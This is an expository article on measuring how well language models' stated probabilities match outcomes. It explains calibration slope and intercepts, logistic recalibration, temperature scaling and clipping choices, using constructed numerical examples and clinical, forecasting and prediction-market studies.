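# Calibration slope, overconfidence and verdict-flip rate as measures of language models' probability judgments

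## Stated probabilities, verdicts and outcomes

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers now use these models not only to write but also to check whether a document supports a claim, sort patients by urgency, forecast events, and grade other models' writing. In all these jobs the model can give a probability, which a person or a piece of software then acts on. The calibration slope, overconfidence and the verdict-flip rate measure how far people can rely on that probability and the decision based on it. These measures build on older ideas from statistics and weather forecasting.

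Suppose an assistant program writes that a clinic closed its night service in March. A second model receives this claim with the minutes of the clinic's board and must state the probability that the claim is true. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) studies this kind of task, which arises whenever a system fetches documents and has a model write an answer from them. In the paper's data, human annotators marked each claim as supported or unsupported based only on the supplied document, so a claim that is true in the world but does not follow from the document is marked unsupported. The annotators' mark is the outcome, 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. For a forecast, the outcome is whatever happens later, and for a medical case it may be the confirmed diagnosis.

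### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a number from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100, and use software to extract it from the reply. For questions with several options, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had the model assign a probability to every option and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1 (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*).

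Many prompts instead ask for a verdict and a confidence in that verdict, which must be converted to a probability that the claim is true. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, convert a "true" with confidence c to a probability of c, and a "false" with confidence c to 1 − c. A "false" with confidence 0.95 is therefore a stated probability of 0.05. Anyone who skips this step will count a confident and correct "false" as a bad mistake. Conversely, if the stated probability is p, the confidence in the chosen verdict is the larger of p and 1 − p.

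The number can also come from the model's token probabilities. Before it emits a token, the model computes a score for every token it could emit. If the prompt restricts the reply to a few labels, each a single token, as *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) prescribes for multiple-choice answers, one can take the scores of those labels alone and normalise them:

p = exp(score of "yes") / (exp(score of "yes") + exp(score of "no"))

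Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.4 for "yes" and −1.5 for "no". The probabilities are then 0.67 and 0.22, with the remaining 0.11 on other tokens. Dividing 0.67 by the sum of 0.67 and 0.22 gives 0.75.

This method works only if the provider returns token probabilities. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, that Google withdrew them from Gemini at version 3.1 Pro, and that several of OpenAI's GPT models supply them. The interface for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for them, according to Do Rosario and Atef. Token probabilities also depend on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, therefore treat an answer's probability after a bare question and its probability after the prompt that originally produced it as separate measurements.

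The last method is to send the question several times, with random sampling switched on, and count the answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the share of the most common answer serves as the confidence. If the model answers "true" in eight of ten runs, the claim gets a probability of 0.8. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one and allow only eleven different values. The results are also noisy. A model whose long-run share is 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.14 over ten runs, so it could easily answer "true" six or nine times. Some researchers combine methods. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) runs the prompt for a written confidence several times and uses the average as the final score.

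There is little reason to assume that all these numbers measure the same thing. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, point out that when a model writes that it is 80% confident, the written number and the probability that the model assigned to writing it are different quantities, and it is unclear which one to trust. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, likewise object to treating written confidence and agreement among samples as interchangeable. The term "stated probability" covers all of these numbers, but any figure computed from them should come with a note of how those numbers were obtained.

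### From a probability to a verdict

A verdict is a yes or a no. Software obtains it by comparing the stated probability with a decision threshold, usually 0.5, so a claim with a stated probability of 0.75 counts as "true". The model may also write the verdict itself, in which case the verdict and the probability can disagree. Hsiao asks for both and compares the accuracy of the written verdicts with the highest accuracy that any threshold on the stated probabilities would have given.

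A threshold of 0.5 is appropriate when both mistakes are equally bad, but in the clinic case they are not. Rejecting a supported claim leads to a second attempt or a cautious footnote, whereas approving an unsupported one passes an error on to a reader who believes that somebody has checked it. If the first mistake does 1 unit of harm and the second does 9, approving a claim with probability p has an expected harm of 9(1 − p) and rejecting it has an expected harm of p, so approval is better only when p exceeds 0.9. This calculation assumes that claims given a probability of 0.9 are supported nine times in ten. If they are supported only seven times in ten, the software will still approve them, even though rejecting them would do less harm on average.

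Converting a probability to a verdict also loses information. Stated probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "true", while 0.49 becomes "false". The margin is the distance between the stated probability and the threshold, and when it is small, a small change in the probability is enough to flip the verdict.

### Odds and log-odds

The odds of a claim are p/(1 − p), the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds.

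| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

Log-odds are symmetric around a probability of 0.5, so 0.75 has log-odds of 1.10 and 0.25 has log-odds of −1.10. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 is larger in log-odds (2.40) than the step from 0.5 to 0.9 (2.20), although it looks minor on the probability scale. Log-odds represent evidence more faithfully than probabilities do, because evidence of a given strength adds the same amount from any starting point. If a passage in the minutes is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, a correct update triples the odds, which adds 1.10 to the log-odds. One such passage takes the claim from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second, independent one takes it to 0.9. The scale also suits the token method, since the difference between the scores of "yes" and "no"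 is the log-odds of the claim. A stated probability of exactly 0 or 1 cannot be placed on the scale because its log-odds are infinite.

### Calibration and the measures around it

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. Calibration is a property of a collection of claims, so no single outcome can confirm or refute it. Most machine-learning papers follow the formulation in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), in which 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. This condition applies to confidence in the chosen answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as slightly weaker than a condition on the probability of each possible answer.

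A model can meet the weaker condition even when its stated probabilities are consistently too high. In a constructed example, a model gives 100 claims a probability of 0.8, and 70 of them are true. It gives another 100 claims a probability of 0.2, and 10 of them are true. The stated probabilities are therefore ten percentage points too high in both groups. The model's verdicts are right for 70 claims in the first group and 90 in the second, or 160 out of 200. This overall accuracy of 80% matches the model's confidence, which is 0.8 for every verdict.

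A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the predictions are too high. In the example above, a diagram of the claim probabilities has two points below the diagonal, while a diagram of the confidences has a single point on it. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a handful of cases.

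Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins of the confidence diagram, weighted by bin size. If 48 of 60 verdicts at confidence 0.9 are right, and 26 of 40 verdicts at confidence 0.6 are right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Confidence was too high in the first group and too low in the second, but ECE ignores the direction of the gaps. It also depends on the number of bins and how the analyst draws them.

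The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, and lower is better. A model that states 0.5 for every claim scores 0.25. Ghosh and colleagues use a standard decomposition of the score into reliability (the calibration error), resolution (how far the observed frequencies in the bins differ from the overall frequency) and uncertainty (how much the outcomes themselves vary). Resolution lowers the score and the other two raise it. If 60% of all claims are true and a model states 0.6 for each of them, its reliability error and ECE are both zero, but so is its resolution, and its Brier score is 0.24.

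Such a model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank true claims above false ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim is given a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the claims, so halving all the log-odds leaves it unchanged, however much this affects calibration. In addition, do Rosario and Atef compute a second kind of AUROC, which measures whether confidence is higher on the claims a model judges correctly than on those it gets wrong. A system that forwards doubtful cases needs this second kind of discrimination.

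### Matching the world and responding to the input

The discussion so far has covered whether a model's stated probabilities match outcomes. Good calibration does not show that they also respond properly when the input changes.

Li and colleagues demonstrate the gap with a model that must judge, before answering, whether it has enough evidence to answer correctly. Their example is a patient with two months of fatigue who appears iron deficient until further blood tests point to celiac disease. To use invented figures, suppose a model finds the right diagnosis in 40% of such cases from the history alone and in 90% once it has the tests. If it states 65% in both situations, and the two are equally common, its confidence matches its overall success rate but can't help anyone decide whether to order the tests, because it is the same with or without them.

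Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) make the same point by simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They drew a difficulty for each of 100,000 imaginary questions and generated ten answers to each. The chance that an answer was correct depended on the difficulty. A rule that rated each answer using only the question's difficulty reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but its sensitivity to a change of answer was zero.

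A model's stated probability should respond to the content of the evidence. It should stay the same if someone rewords the clinic's minutes without changing their content, but fall if someone adds a page recording that the night service ran until June. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests whether models respond to evidence by presenting the same hypothesis with zero to sixteen pieces of it. The probability given with no evidence is the model's prior, and only a change from that prior can show that the evidence had an effect.

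The calibration slope shows whether stated probabilities are too close to 0 and 1 or too close to the middle. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence in the chosen verdicts exceeds the share of those verdicts that are right. Both measures compare a model's judgments with outcomes. The verdict-flip rate measures how the judgments respond to a change in the input, as the share of verdicts that differ between two versions of it.

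### Where the numbers go to work

The most direct use of stated probabilities is escalation, in which a system handles confident cases automatically and passes the rest to a human reviewer or a more expensive model. Sun and colleagues, who mention medical triage and content moderation, describe the confidence threshold as a trade-off between coverage (the share of cases the system handles alone) and risk (the error rate among those cases). If a model only writes 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95, there may be no threshold that automates the most confident 70% of cases, and rescaling the probabilities afterward cannot separate cases that received the same probability. A threshold is also specific to the prompt used when it was chosen, and Kim and Kang advise setting it in the context where the score will be used.

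The effect of a wrong scale on triage is easiest to see in medicine, where the problem predates language models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two statistical models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention. The other overestimates risk and selects 206, even though its AUROC is slightly higher.

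When a model grades the output of other models, its verdicts may decide which of them a developer releases. If rewording the grading prompt without changing its meaning flips one verdict in ten, and the candidates are two points apart, the ranking may depend more on the wording than on the candidates. For forecasts, calibration can't be measured until the outcomes are known, which may take a year or more for a question about next year. But developers can test whether rewording the question changes a forecast on the same day the model makes it.

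## Calibration slope: the regression and what its number says

The calibration slope is a coefficient from a logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to a number. Here the outcome is whether each claim is true, and the number is the log-odds of the claim's stated probability. The statistician David Cox proposed this regression in *Two further applications of a model for binary regression* (1958). The slope later became a common check on clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a disease or complication.

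If y is the outcome and p is the stated probability, the model is

logit P(y = 1) = a + b · logit(p)

and b is the calibration slope. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fits the same equation to prediction markets, where a contract pays one dollar if an event happens and people often read its price as a probability. The fitting procedure finds the a and b that maximise the log-likelihood

ℓ(a, b) = Σ [y log π + (1 − y) log(1 − π)]

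where π is the probability that the equation gives for a claim, and the sum runs over all claims. If a is 0 and b is 1, π equals the stated probability and the equation changes nothing.

The equation is easier to interpret in odds:

actual odds = e^a × (stated odds)^b

The slope is therefore the exponent on the stated odds. If the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 0.5, the actual odds are the square root of the stated odds.

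### Fitting the slope to 200 claims

In a constructed example, a model gives 100 claims a probability of 0.9, and 75 of them are true. It gives another 100 claims a probability of 0.1, and 25 of them are true. The stated log-odds are ln 9 = 2.20 in the first group and −2.20 in the second, while the observed log-odds are ln 3 = 1.10 and −1.10. With two groups and two unknowns, the regression fits the data exactly:

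a + 2.20b = 1.10

a − 2.20b = −1.10

Adding the two equations gives a = 0, and subtracting them gives b = ln 3 / ln 9 = 0.5.

The standard error of the slope comes from the sampling error in the two groups. If a share q of n claims is true, the observed log-odds have a variance of about 1/(nq(1 − q)), which is 1/18.75 = 0.053 in each group. The slope is the difference between the two observed log-odds divided by 4.39, the difference between the two stated log-odds. Its standard error is therefore √(0.053 + 0.053) / 4.39, or about 0.074, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.65. This calculation treats the claims as independent, so the interval is too narrow if many of them come from the same few documents.

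The Cox test, a likelihood ratio test, checks both coefficients at once by comparing the fitted equation with one in which a = 0 and b = 1. The test statistic here is 36.9, far above the 5% cut-off of 5.99.

The fitted equation can also correct new probabilities. A stated 0.9 becomes 0.75, which matches the data. A stated 0.99 has odds of 99, whose square root is 9.95, so the corrected probability is about 0.91. The model never stated 0.99 in these data, so this second correction is an extrapolation, accurate only if the same power applies to more extreme probabilities.

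### What different slopes mean

The table shows how often claims are true at three stated probabilities when a is 0.

| Slope b | Stated 0.6 | Stated 0.9 | Stated 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

A slope below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. In clinical prediction the usual cause is overfitting, in which a model built on too few patients fits random noise. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, measured the slope in simulations where every patient's true risk was known. When a penalised form of logistic regression was fitted to only 200 patients, 10% of whom had the event, its median slope was between 0.72 and 0.75. TabPFN-3.5,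 a neural network pretrained on simulated tables, tended to give probabilities that were too moderate, with median slopes from 1.02 to 1.19 across samples of 200 and 500.

A slope above 1 means the probabilities are too close to 50%. Le found this pattern in political contracts on the exchange Kalshi, where the slope was 1.83 for trades made between two days and a month before a contract closed. If we apply only that slope, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Weather contracts had slopes between 0.69 and 0.97 in their last 48 hours, so their prices were too extreme.

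When the slope is near 0, claims with high stated probabilities are true about as often as claims with low ones. A few extremely confident mistakes can also pull the slope toward 0, so it matters how the analysis handles probabilities at or near 0 and 1. When the slope is negative, claims with higher stated probabilities are true less often. Before concluding that a model judges claims backwards, an analyst should check for swapped labels. Since logit(1 − p) = −logit(p), recording the probability of "unsupported" as the probability of "supported" reverses the sign of the slope without changing its size.

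If a model gives every claim the same probability, the slope cannot be estimated, because no amount of data can separate a from b.

### Two different intercepts

Researchers use the word "intercept" for two numbers. The first is *a*, which the regression estimates together with *b*. It is the log-odds that a claim is true when its stated probability is 0.5, because logit(0.5) is 0.

The second comes from a separate regression in which the slope is fixed at 1:

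logit P(y = 1) = a₁ + logit(p)

In statistical software, the analyst enters logit(p) as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1 instead of estimated. The resulting intercept measures calibration-in-the-large, which is whether the probabilities are too high overall (a negative intercept) or too low (a positive one). It is 0 exactly when the average stated probability equals the share of true claims. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues use this second version of the intercept in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

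The joint intercept and calibration-in-the-large can differ a great deal. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to 150 claims, of which 100 are true, and 0.9 to another 100 claims, of which 75 are true. The joint regression gives b = 0.5 and a = 0, as in the first example. But the average stated probability is 0.84 and only 70% of the claims are true, so the intercept with the slope fixed at 1 is −0.83. Anyone who read the joint intercept as calibration-in-the-large would conclude that the stated probabilities were right on average, when they were 14 percentage points too high.

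This happens because the fitted curve crosses the diagonal of the reliability diagram where the stated log-odds equal a/(1 − b). In this example that value is 0, which is a probability of 0.5. Every claim lies above that point, so every stated probability is too high. In the first example the claims lay on both sides of it, and the errors cancelled out on average. A low slope therefore means that the model's high probabilities are too high and its low ones too low only if its probabilities extend to both sides of the crossing point. For this reason, Le reads the slope as a sign of overconfidence or underconfidence only where the intercept is close to zero, and reports both coefficients.

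Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a medical model that showed both kinds of error. Researchers developed it to predict obstructive coronary artery disease using 5,677 patients at 18 centres, 31% of whom had the disease, then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high overall and too spread out. The overestimation is surprising because a model from a lower-risk population might be expected to underestimate risk in a higher-risk one. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the Austrian data improved its calibration.

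### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

Mean calibration requires only that the average stated probability match the share of true claims. A model that states this share for every claim meets the requirement, even though its probabilities do not distinguish true claims from false ones.

Weak calibration, the level that the logistic regression tests, requires a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Even this can be hard to achieve. Ebrahim counted a simulated model as weakly calibrated if its average risk was within 0.01 of the truth and its slope and intercept were each within 0.1 of their ideal values, with a tighter limit on the average for rare events. When trained on 3,000 patients, three of the methods met this standard in 63% to 83% of samples if 10% or 30% of patients had the event, but in only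 35% to 50% if 3% did.

Moderate calibration is the ordinary kind, in which stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

Strong calibration requires the probabilities to be right for every combination of the characteristics the model uses. Suppose a model gives 200 claims a probability of 0.7 and 140 of them are true, including 90 of the 100 about board minutes and 50 of the 100 about laboratory reports. The model is moderately calibrated at 0.7 but not strongly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration unrealistic and warn that pursuing it encourages overly complex models. They recommend aiming for moderate calibration.

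A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 do not guarantee moderate calibration, because the regression has only two coefficients with which to describe the whole curve. Its estimates are exactly a = 0 and b = 1 whenever two sums over the claims are zero:

Σ (y − p) = 0 and Σ (y − p) · logit(p) = 0

Large errors can cancel out in both sums. In the following constructed example, a model gives each of four probabilities to 100 claims.

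| Stated probability | True claims out of 100 | Difference from expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85 | −5 |
| 0.75 | 85 | +10 |
| 0.25 | 15 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 15 | +5 |

The differences add up to zero. The log-odds of 0.9 are exactly twice those of 0.75, so an error of −5 at 0.9 cancels an error of +10 at 0.75 in the second sum, and the same happens on the lower side. The slope is therefore 1 and the intercept is 0, even though all four stated probabilities are wrong. Claims at 0.75 are true as often as claims at 0.9, so the distinction between them carries no information. Software that approves only claims above 0.8 would still reject the claims at 0.75.

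Van Calster and colleagues produced the same effect in simulations with 10,000 patients. In one, they fitted a logistic regression without a logarithmic transformation that the true relationship required. In another, they left out a strong interaction between two predictors. Both models had a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on the data used to fit them, as standard logistic regression always does, but a flexible curve revealed the errors. A language model's probabilities, once corrected with the equation above, will also have these perfect values on the claims used to fit the correction, so they need testing on other claims.

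A flexible curve follows the observed frequencies without assuming that they form a straight line on the log-odds scale. Le uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that the actual probability never falls as the stated one rises. At a price of 0.75, the isotonic estimate was 0.886 for political contracts and 0.691 for weather contracts, consistent with their slopes. Such curves need more data than a slope does. Van Calster and colleagues suggest at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without it, and in their 2019 paper they accept the slope and intercept alone when the dataset is small.

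They also prove that acting on moderately calibrated probabilities is never worse than the better of two policies, approving everything and approving nothing. They measure this by net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, divided by the number of cases. At a decision threshold t, the weight is t/(1 − t).

The first constructed example shows what can happen without this guarantee. At a threshold of 0.8, one wrong approval cancels the benefit of four right ones. Software that uses the stated probability of 0.9 approves 75 true claims and 25 false ones, for a net benefit of (75 − 4 × 25)/200 = −0.125. The fitted equation lowers 0.9 to 0.75, which is below the threshold, so software that uses the corrected probability approves nothing and has a net benefit of 0.

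### Does the slope measure calibration?

Stevens and Poppe (2019), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, argue that the slope does not by itself measure calibration and that its name is misleading. In 1958, Cox called the slope a measure of "spread", meaning whether predicted probabilities vary too much or too little, and did not use the word "calibration".

Probabilities can have the right spread and still all be wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 claims a probability of 0.9 and 75 are true, and it gives another 100 a probability of 0.75 and 50 are true. The stated probabilities are 15 points too high in the first group and 25 points too high in the second. But the actual odds are a third of the stated odds in both groups, so b is exactly 1 and the whole error appears in the intercept, which is −1.10.

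Stevens and Poppe made a similar point with a published equation that predicts how much a patient's diastolic blood pressure differs between the clinic and home. The outcome is continuous, so the slope comes from a linear regression, but the logic is the same. The slope in one validation dataset was 1.015. They then added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. The altered equation overestimated the difference for every patient, by 4 to 60 mm Hg, and its slope was still 1.015.

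They also searched for medical papers from 2016 and 2017 to see how researchers use the term "calibration slope". They found 40 that mentioned it, of which seven were about methodology. Of the 33 that validated a model, 25 explicitly interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration, one interpreted it as a measure of discrimination, and seven did neither. Seventeen used it as their only measure of calibration. Only nine also reported the intercept, and six used some other measure of the overall level.

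Their last piece of evidence comes from a prediction rule for deep vein thrombosis. Another team had developed the rule on 11 datasets and tested it on a twelfth, repeating this until each dataset had served as the test. Across the 12 tests, the slope had a correlation of 0.95 with the c-statistic (another name for the AUROC) and almost none (0.016) with the ratio that measured overall calibration.

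This correlation is less of a problem than it first appears. Suppose a model keeps stating 0.9 and 0.1 while the claims get harder, so that 60% of the claims given 0.9 are true instead of 75%, and 40% of those given 0.1 instead of 25%. Its slope falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Discrimination falls too, and the stated probabilities are now much too extreme for how well the model separates true claims from false ones. The slope and the AUROC therefore tend to move together when similar models are tested on easier and harder datasets. They are still distinct, because halving all the log-odds doubles the slope without changing the AUROC. *Use and misuse of the calibration slope* (Stevens and Poppe, 2020), a later conference abstract, proposes that calibration and discrimination are not a dichotomy, which fits this behaviour better than assigning the slope wholly to one or the other.

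A model with a slope of 1 might still overestimate every probability, so the practical response is to report more than the slope. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the calibration curve, intercept and slope together when testing a model on new data. Stevens and Poppe also want the slope accompanied by the intercept or another measure of the overall level, so the two groups disagree more about terminology than about statistics. Stevens and Poppe would prefer the name "the Cox slope", although they concede that the existing name is deeply embedded.

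### Related numbers that are easy to confuse with the slope

Platt scaling uses the same regression as a correction. It replaces a stated probability with

corrected p = σ(a + b · logit(p)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

An analyst estimates a and b on claims with known outcomes and applies them to new ones. When the input is the log-odds of a probability, the Platt coefficient is the calibration slope of the uncorrected probabilities. Platt scaling also works on raw scores that are not log-odds, but then the coefficient depends on the score's units, so a value of 1 has no special meaning.

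Fitting the correction on too little data can make predictions less accurate. In one of Ebrahim's simulations, TabPFN-3.5 had learned from 500 patients, and its predictions were on average 0.015 away from the smoothed curve of true risks. After logistic recalibration on another 100 patients, about ten of whom would have had the event, the average distance rose to 0.035.

Temperature scaling leaves out the intercept and divides the log-odds by a single number T:

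corrected p = σ(logit(p)/T)

The multiplier is the inverse temperature, 1/T. A temperature of 2 corrects a slope of 0.5 with an intercept of 0 by pulling the probabilities toward 0.5, while a temperature below 1 pushes them toward 0 or 1. Some models apply a temperature in normal use. TabICLv2, another network in Ebrahim's study, divides its scores by 0.9. In tests with a 10% event rate, switching between 0.9 and 1.0 shifted the calibration intercept by about 0.2. When most predicted risks are below 0.5, pushing them away from 0.5 also lowers their average.

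Fitting a temperature without an intercept can make probabilities look too extreme when the problem is that they are too high. The earlier model, which stated 0.9 and 0.75 when 75% and 50% of the claims were true, has a slope of exactly 1, but its best-fitting temperature is about 2.6. Applying that temperature changes 0.9 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.60, so the first is now too low and the second is still too high.

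Psychologists call the same equation the "linear in log-odds model". *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) uses α for the slope and β for the intercept, with ideal values of 1 and 0. In its experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Their average α was between 0.275 and 0.291 before they saw any AI predictions. At one group's average values, a judgment of 0.9 corresponded to an actual frequency of about two in three. The group that then saw deliberately unadjusted, cautious predictions from an image classifier improved to an average α of 0.547. Studies of how people distort known probabilities often put the judgment on the left side of the equation and the actual probability on the right. An over-extreme judge then has a slope above 1, so readers need to check which way the equation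 is written before comparing results.

The calibration slope also differs from the slope of a straight line drawn through a reliability diagram. Two of the papers in Stevens and Poppe's survey calculated something closer to the straight line's slope, using ten groups of patients ordered by predicted risk. In the first constructed example, the points on the diagram are (0.9, 0.75) and (0.1, 0.25), so the straight line has a slope of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, while the calibration slope is 0.5. If the model had stated 0.99 and 0.01 instead, and the same square-root rule held, the calibration slope would still be 0.5 but the straight line's slope would be 0.83. The straight line's slope also depends on how the analyst groups the predictions.

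An analyst might also regress whether each verdict is right on the confidence in that verdict, rather than regressing the truth of each claim on its stated probability. In the first example, regressing truth on stated probability gives a slope of 0.5, but the slope for verdicts can't be calculated because all 200 have the same confidence, 0.9. None of these slopes measures how far a model's forecast moves as evidence accumulates, because measuring that requires repeated judgments of the same claim.

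## Estimating the slope from numbers a model states

An analyst makes most of the choices that change the slope before fitting the regression to the stated probabilities and outcomes. These choices are what counts as true, how to extract numbers from the replies, and how to handle claims the model is certain about.

### Choosing the event and marking it

The analyst first chooses the event whose probability the model must state. In the clinic example, "the minutes support this claim" and "the night service closed in March" are different events, and the prompt and the outcome must refer to the same one. When a model compares two answers, the event may be "answer A is better than answer B". The analyst should randomise which answer is A, so that a preference for the first answer is not mistaken for a judgment of quality.

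The marking rule also affects the result. Kim and Kang asked models short open questions and normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. When they required an exact match instead, average accuracy across 15 combinations of model and dataset fell from 49% to 39%. The models' written confidence stayed the same and was already above accuracy in all 15 combinations, so the stricter rule made the models look more overconfident.

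### Getting a number out of the reply

A prompt should specify the scale and where the number goes, for example after the word "Probability" on the last line. Kim and Kang's software searches for that label and, if it finds none, takes the first standalone number between 0 and 1. This fallback supplied 331 of 19,604 scores, and leaving those out barely changed the main result. The fallback would be riskier for questions with numerical answers. Scales can also get mixed up, because a reply of "1" means a 1% chance on a scale from 0 to 100 but certainty on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a few such errors can badly distort a slope because they produce extreme probabilities.

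The analyst then converts any verdict and confidence into a probability of the event, and that probability into log-odds. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that skipping the conversion to log-odds distorts temperature scaling, which is designed for unbounded scores. If an analyst uses the probabilities p and 1 − p instead, a temperature of 1, which should change nothing, turns a stated 1 into 0.73 and a stated 0 into 0.27. In a test on about 5,000 film reviews, the stated probabilities were too confident, which should have required a temperature above 1. Without the conversion, the best temperature was 0.31, which would normally indicate a model that is too cautious. Similarly, a slope regression on p instead of logit(p) still produces a coefficient, but 1 is no longer the ideal value.

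### Stated probabilities of 0 and 1

Because a stated probability of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, analysts usually clip it, or replace it with a nearby value such as 0.01 or 0.99. The choice of value can largely determine the slope. In a constructed example, a model gives 100 claims a probability of 100%, and 90 of them are true. It gives another 100 claims a probability of 0%, and 10 of them are true. The observed log-odds are fixed at 2.20 and −2.20, but the stated log-odds depend on the clipping value.

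| 100% clipped to | Stated log-odds | Slope | Corrected value of a stated 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

The last column shows the corrected probability of a new claim using each fitted slope. It ranges from 0.74 to 0.59, even though the model's judgments are the same in every row.

Do Rosario and Atef encountered this problem with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options and writes no text. Jev judged whether documents supported 495 claims and reported its probabilities to two decimals. Of these probabilities, 86 were exactly 0 and 26 were exactly 1. The problem affected the log loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. For ten claims, Jev gave that outcome a probability of 0. When these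 zeros were clipped to 10⁻¹⁵, each of the ten claims added 34.5 to the total, and together they made up 62% of it.

| Clipping constant | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.133 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.715 |
| 0.001 | 0.575 |
| 0.005 | 0.544 |

A forecast of 0.5 for every claim would score 0.693. The same predictions therefore score worse than this uninformative forecast at the two smallest constants and better at the two largest. Although Do Rosario and Atef report no calibration slope, these ten claims would pull one toward 0 in the same way, and closer as the constant shrinks.

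The constant is 0.005 because Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01, so a reported 0 means anything below 0.005. By the same reasoning, a model that writes only multiples of 5% should have its claims of 0% and 100% clipped to 0.025 and 0.975, which gives a slope of 0.60 in the constructed example. An analyst can set the constant from the reporting step before seeing any outcomes, then repeat the fit with a smaller constant to show how much the slope depends on it. It also helps to report the claims given 0% or 100% separately, since a result such as "90% of the claims given 100% were true" requires no constant.

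Another option is to drop extreme probabilities. Le excluded market prices outside 5 to 95 cents because a one-cent change near either end shifts the log-odds a lot. The resulting slope describes only the middle of the scale. That may be acceptable for a market, but removing just the exact zeros and ones from the Jev data would discard 112 of 495 claims, including the ten confident mistakes.

### True claims or right verdicts

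The same judgments can give very different slopes depending on whether the regression predicts the truth of the claims or the correctness of the verdicts. Suppose a model returns 200 verdicts, 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and 100 with a confidence of 0.9, and that 70 of the first group and 80 of the second are right.

If the analyst regresses correctness on the log-odds of stated confidence, the line passes through both groups exactly. The observed log-odds rise from 0.85 to 1.39 while the stated log-odds rise from 0.41 to 2.20, so the slope is 0.54/1.79 = 0.30, and the intercept is 0.73.

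Now suppose that "yes" and "no" verdicts are equally common and equally accurate at each level of confidence. The stated probabilities that the claim is true are then 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Regressing truth on these gives an intercept of 0, by symmetry, and a slope of about 0.70. No line through the origin can match both confidence levels. The fitted line predicts that 57% of claims are true at 0.6, when 70% are, and that 82% are true at 0.9, when 80% are.

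The slope of 0.30 shows that confidence rises much faster than accuracy. Using it as a correction without its intercept would lower a stated 0.6 to 0.53, even though 70% of those verdicts are right. The slope of 0.70 shows that the probabilities are, on balance, too far from 0.5, but it does not reveal that the model is too cautious at 0.6 and too confident at 0.9.

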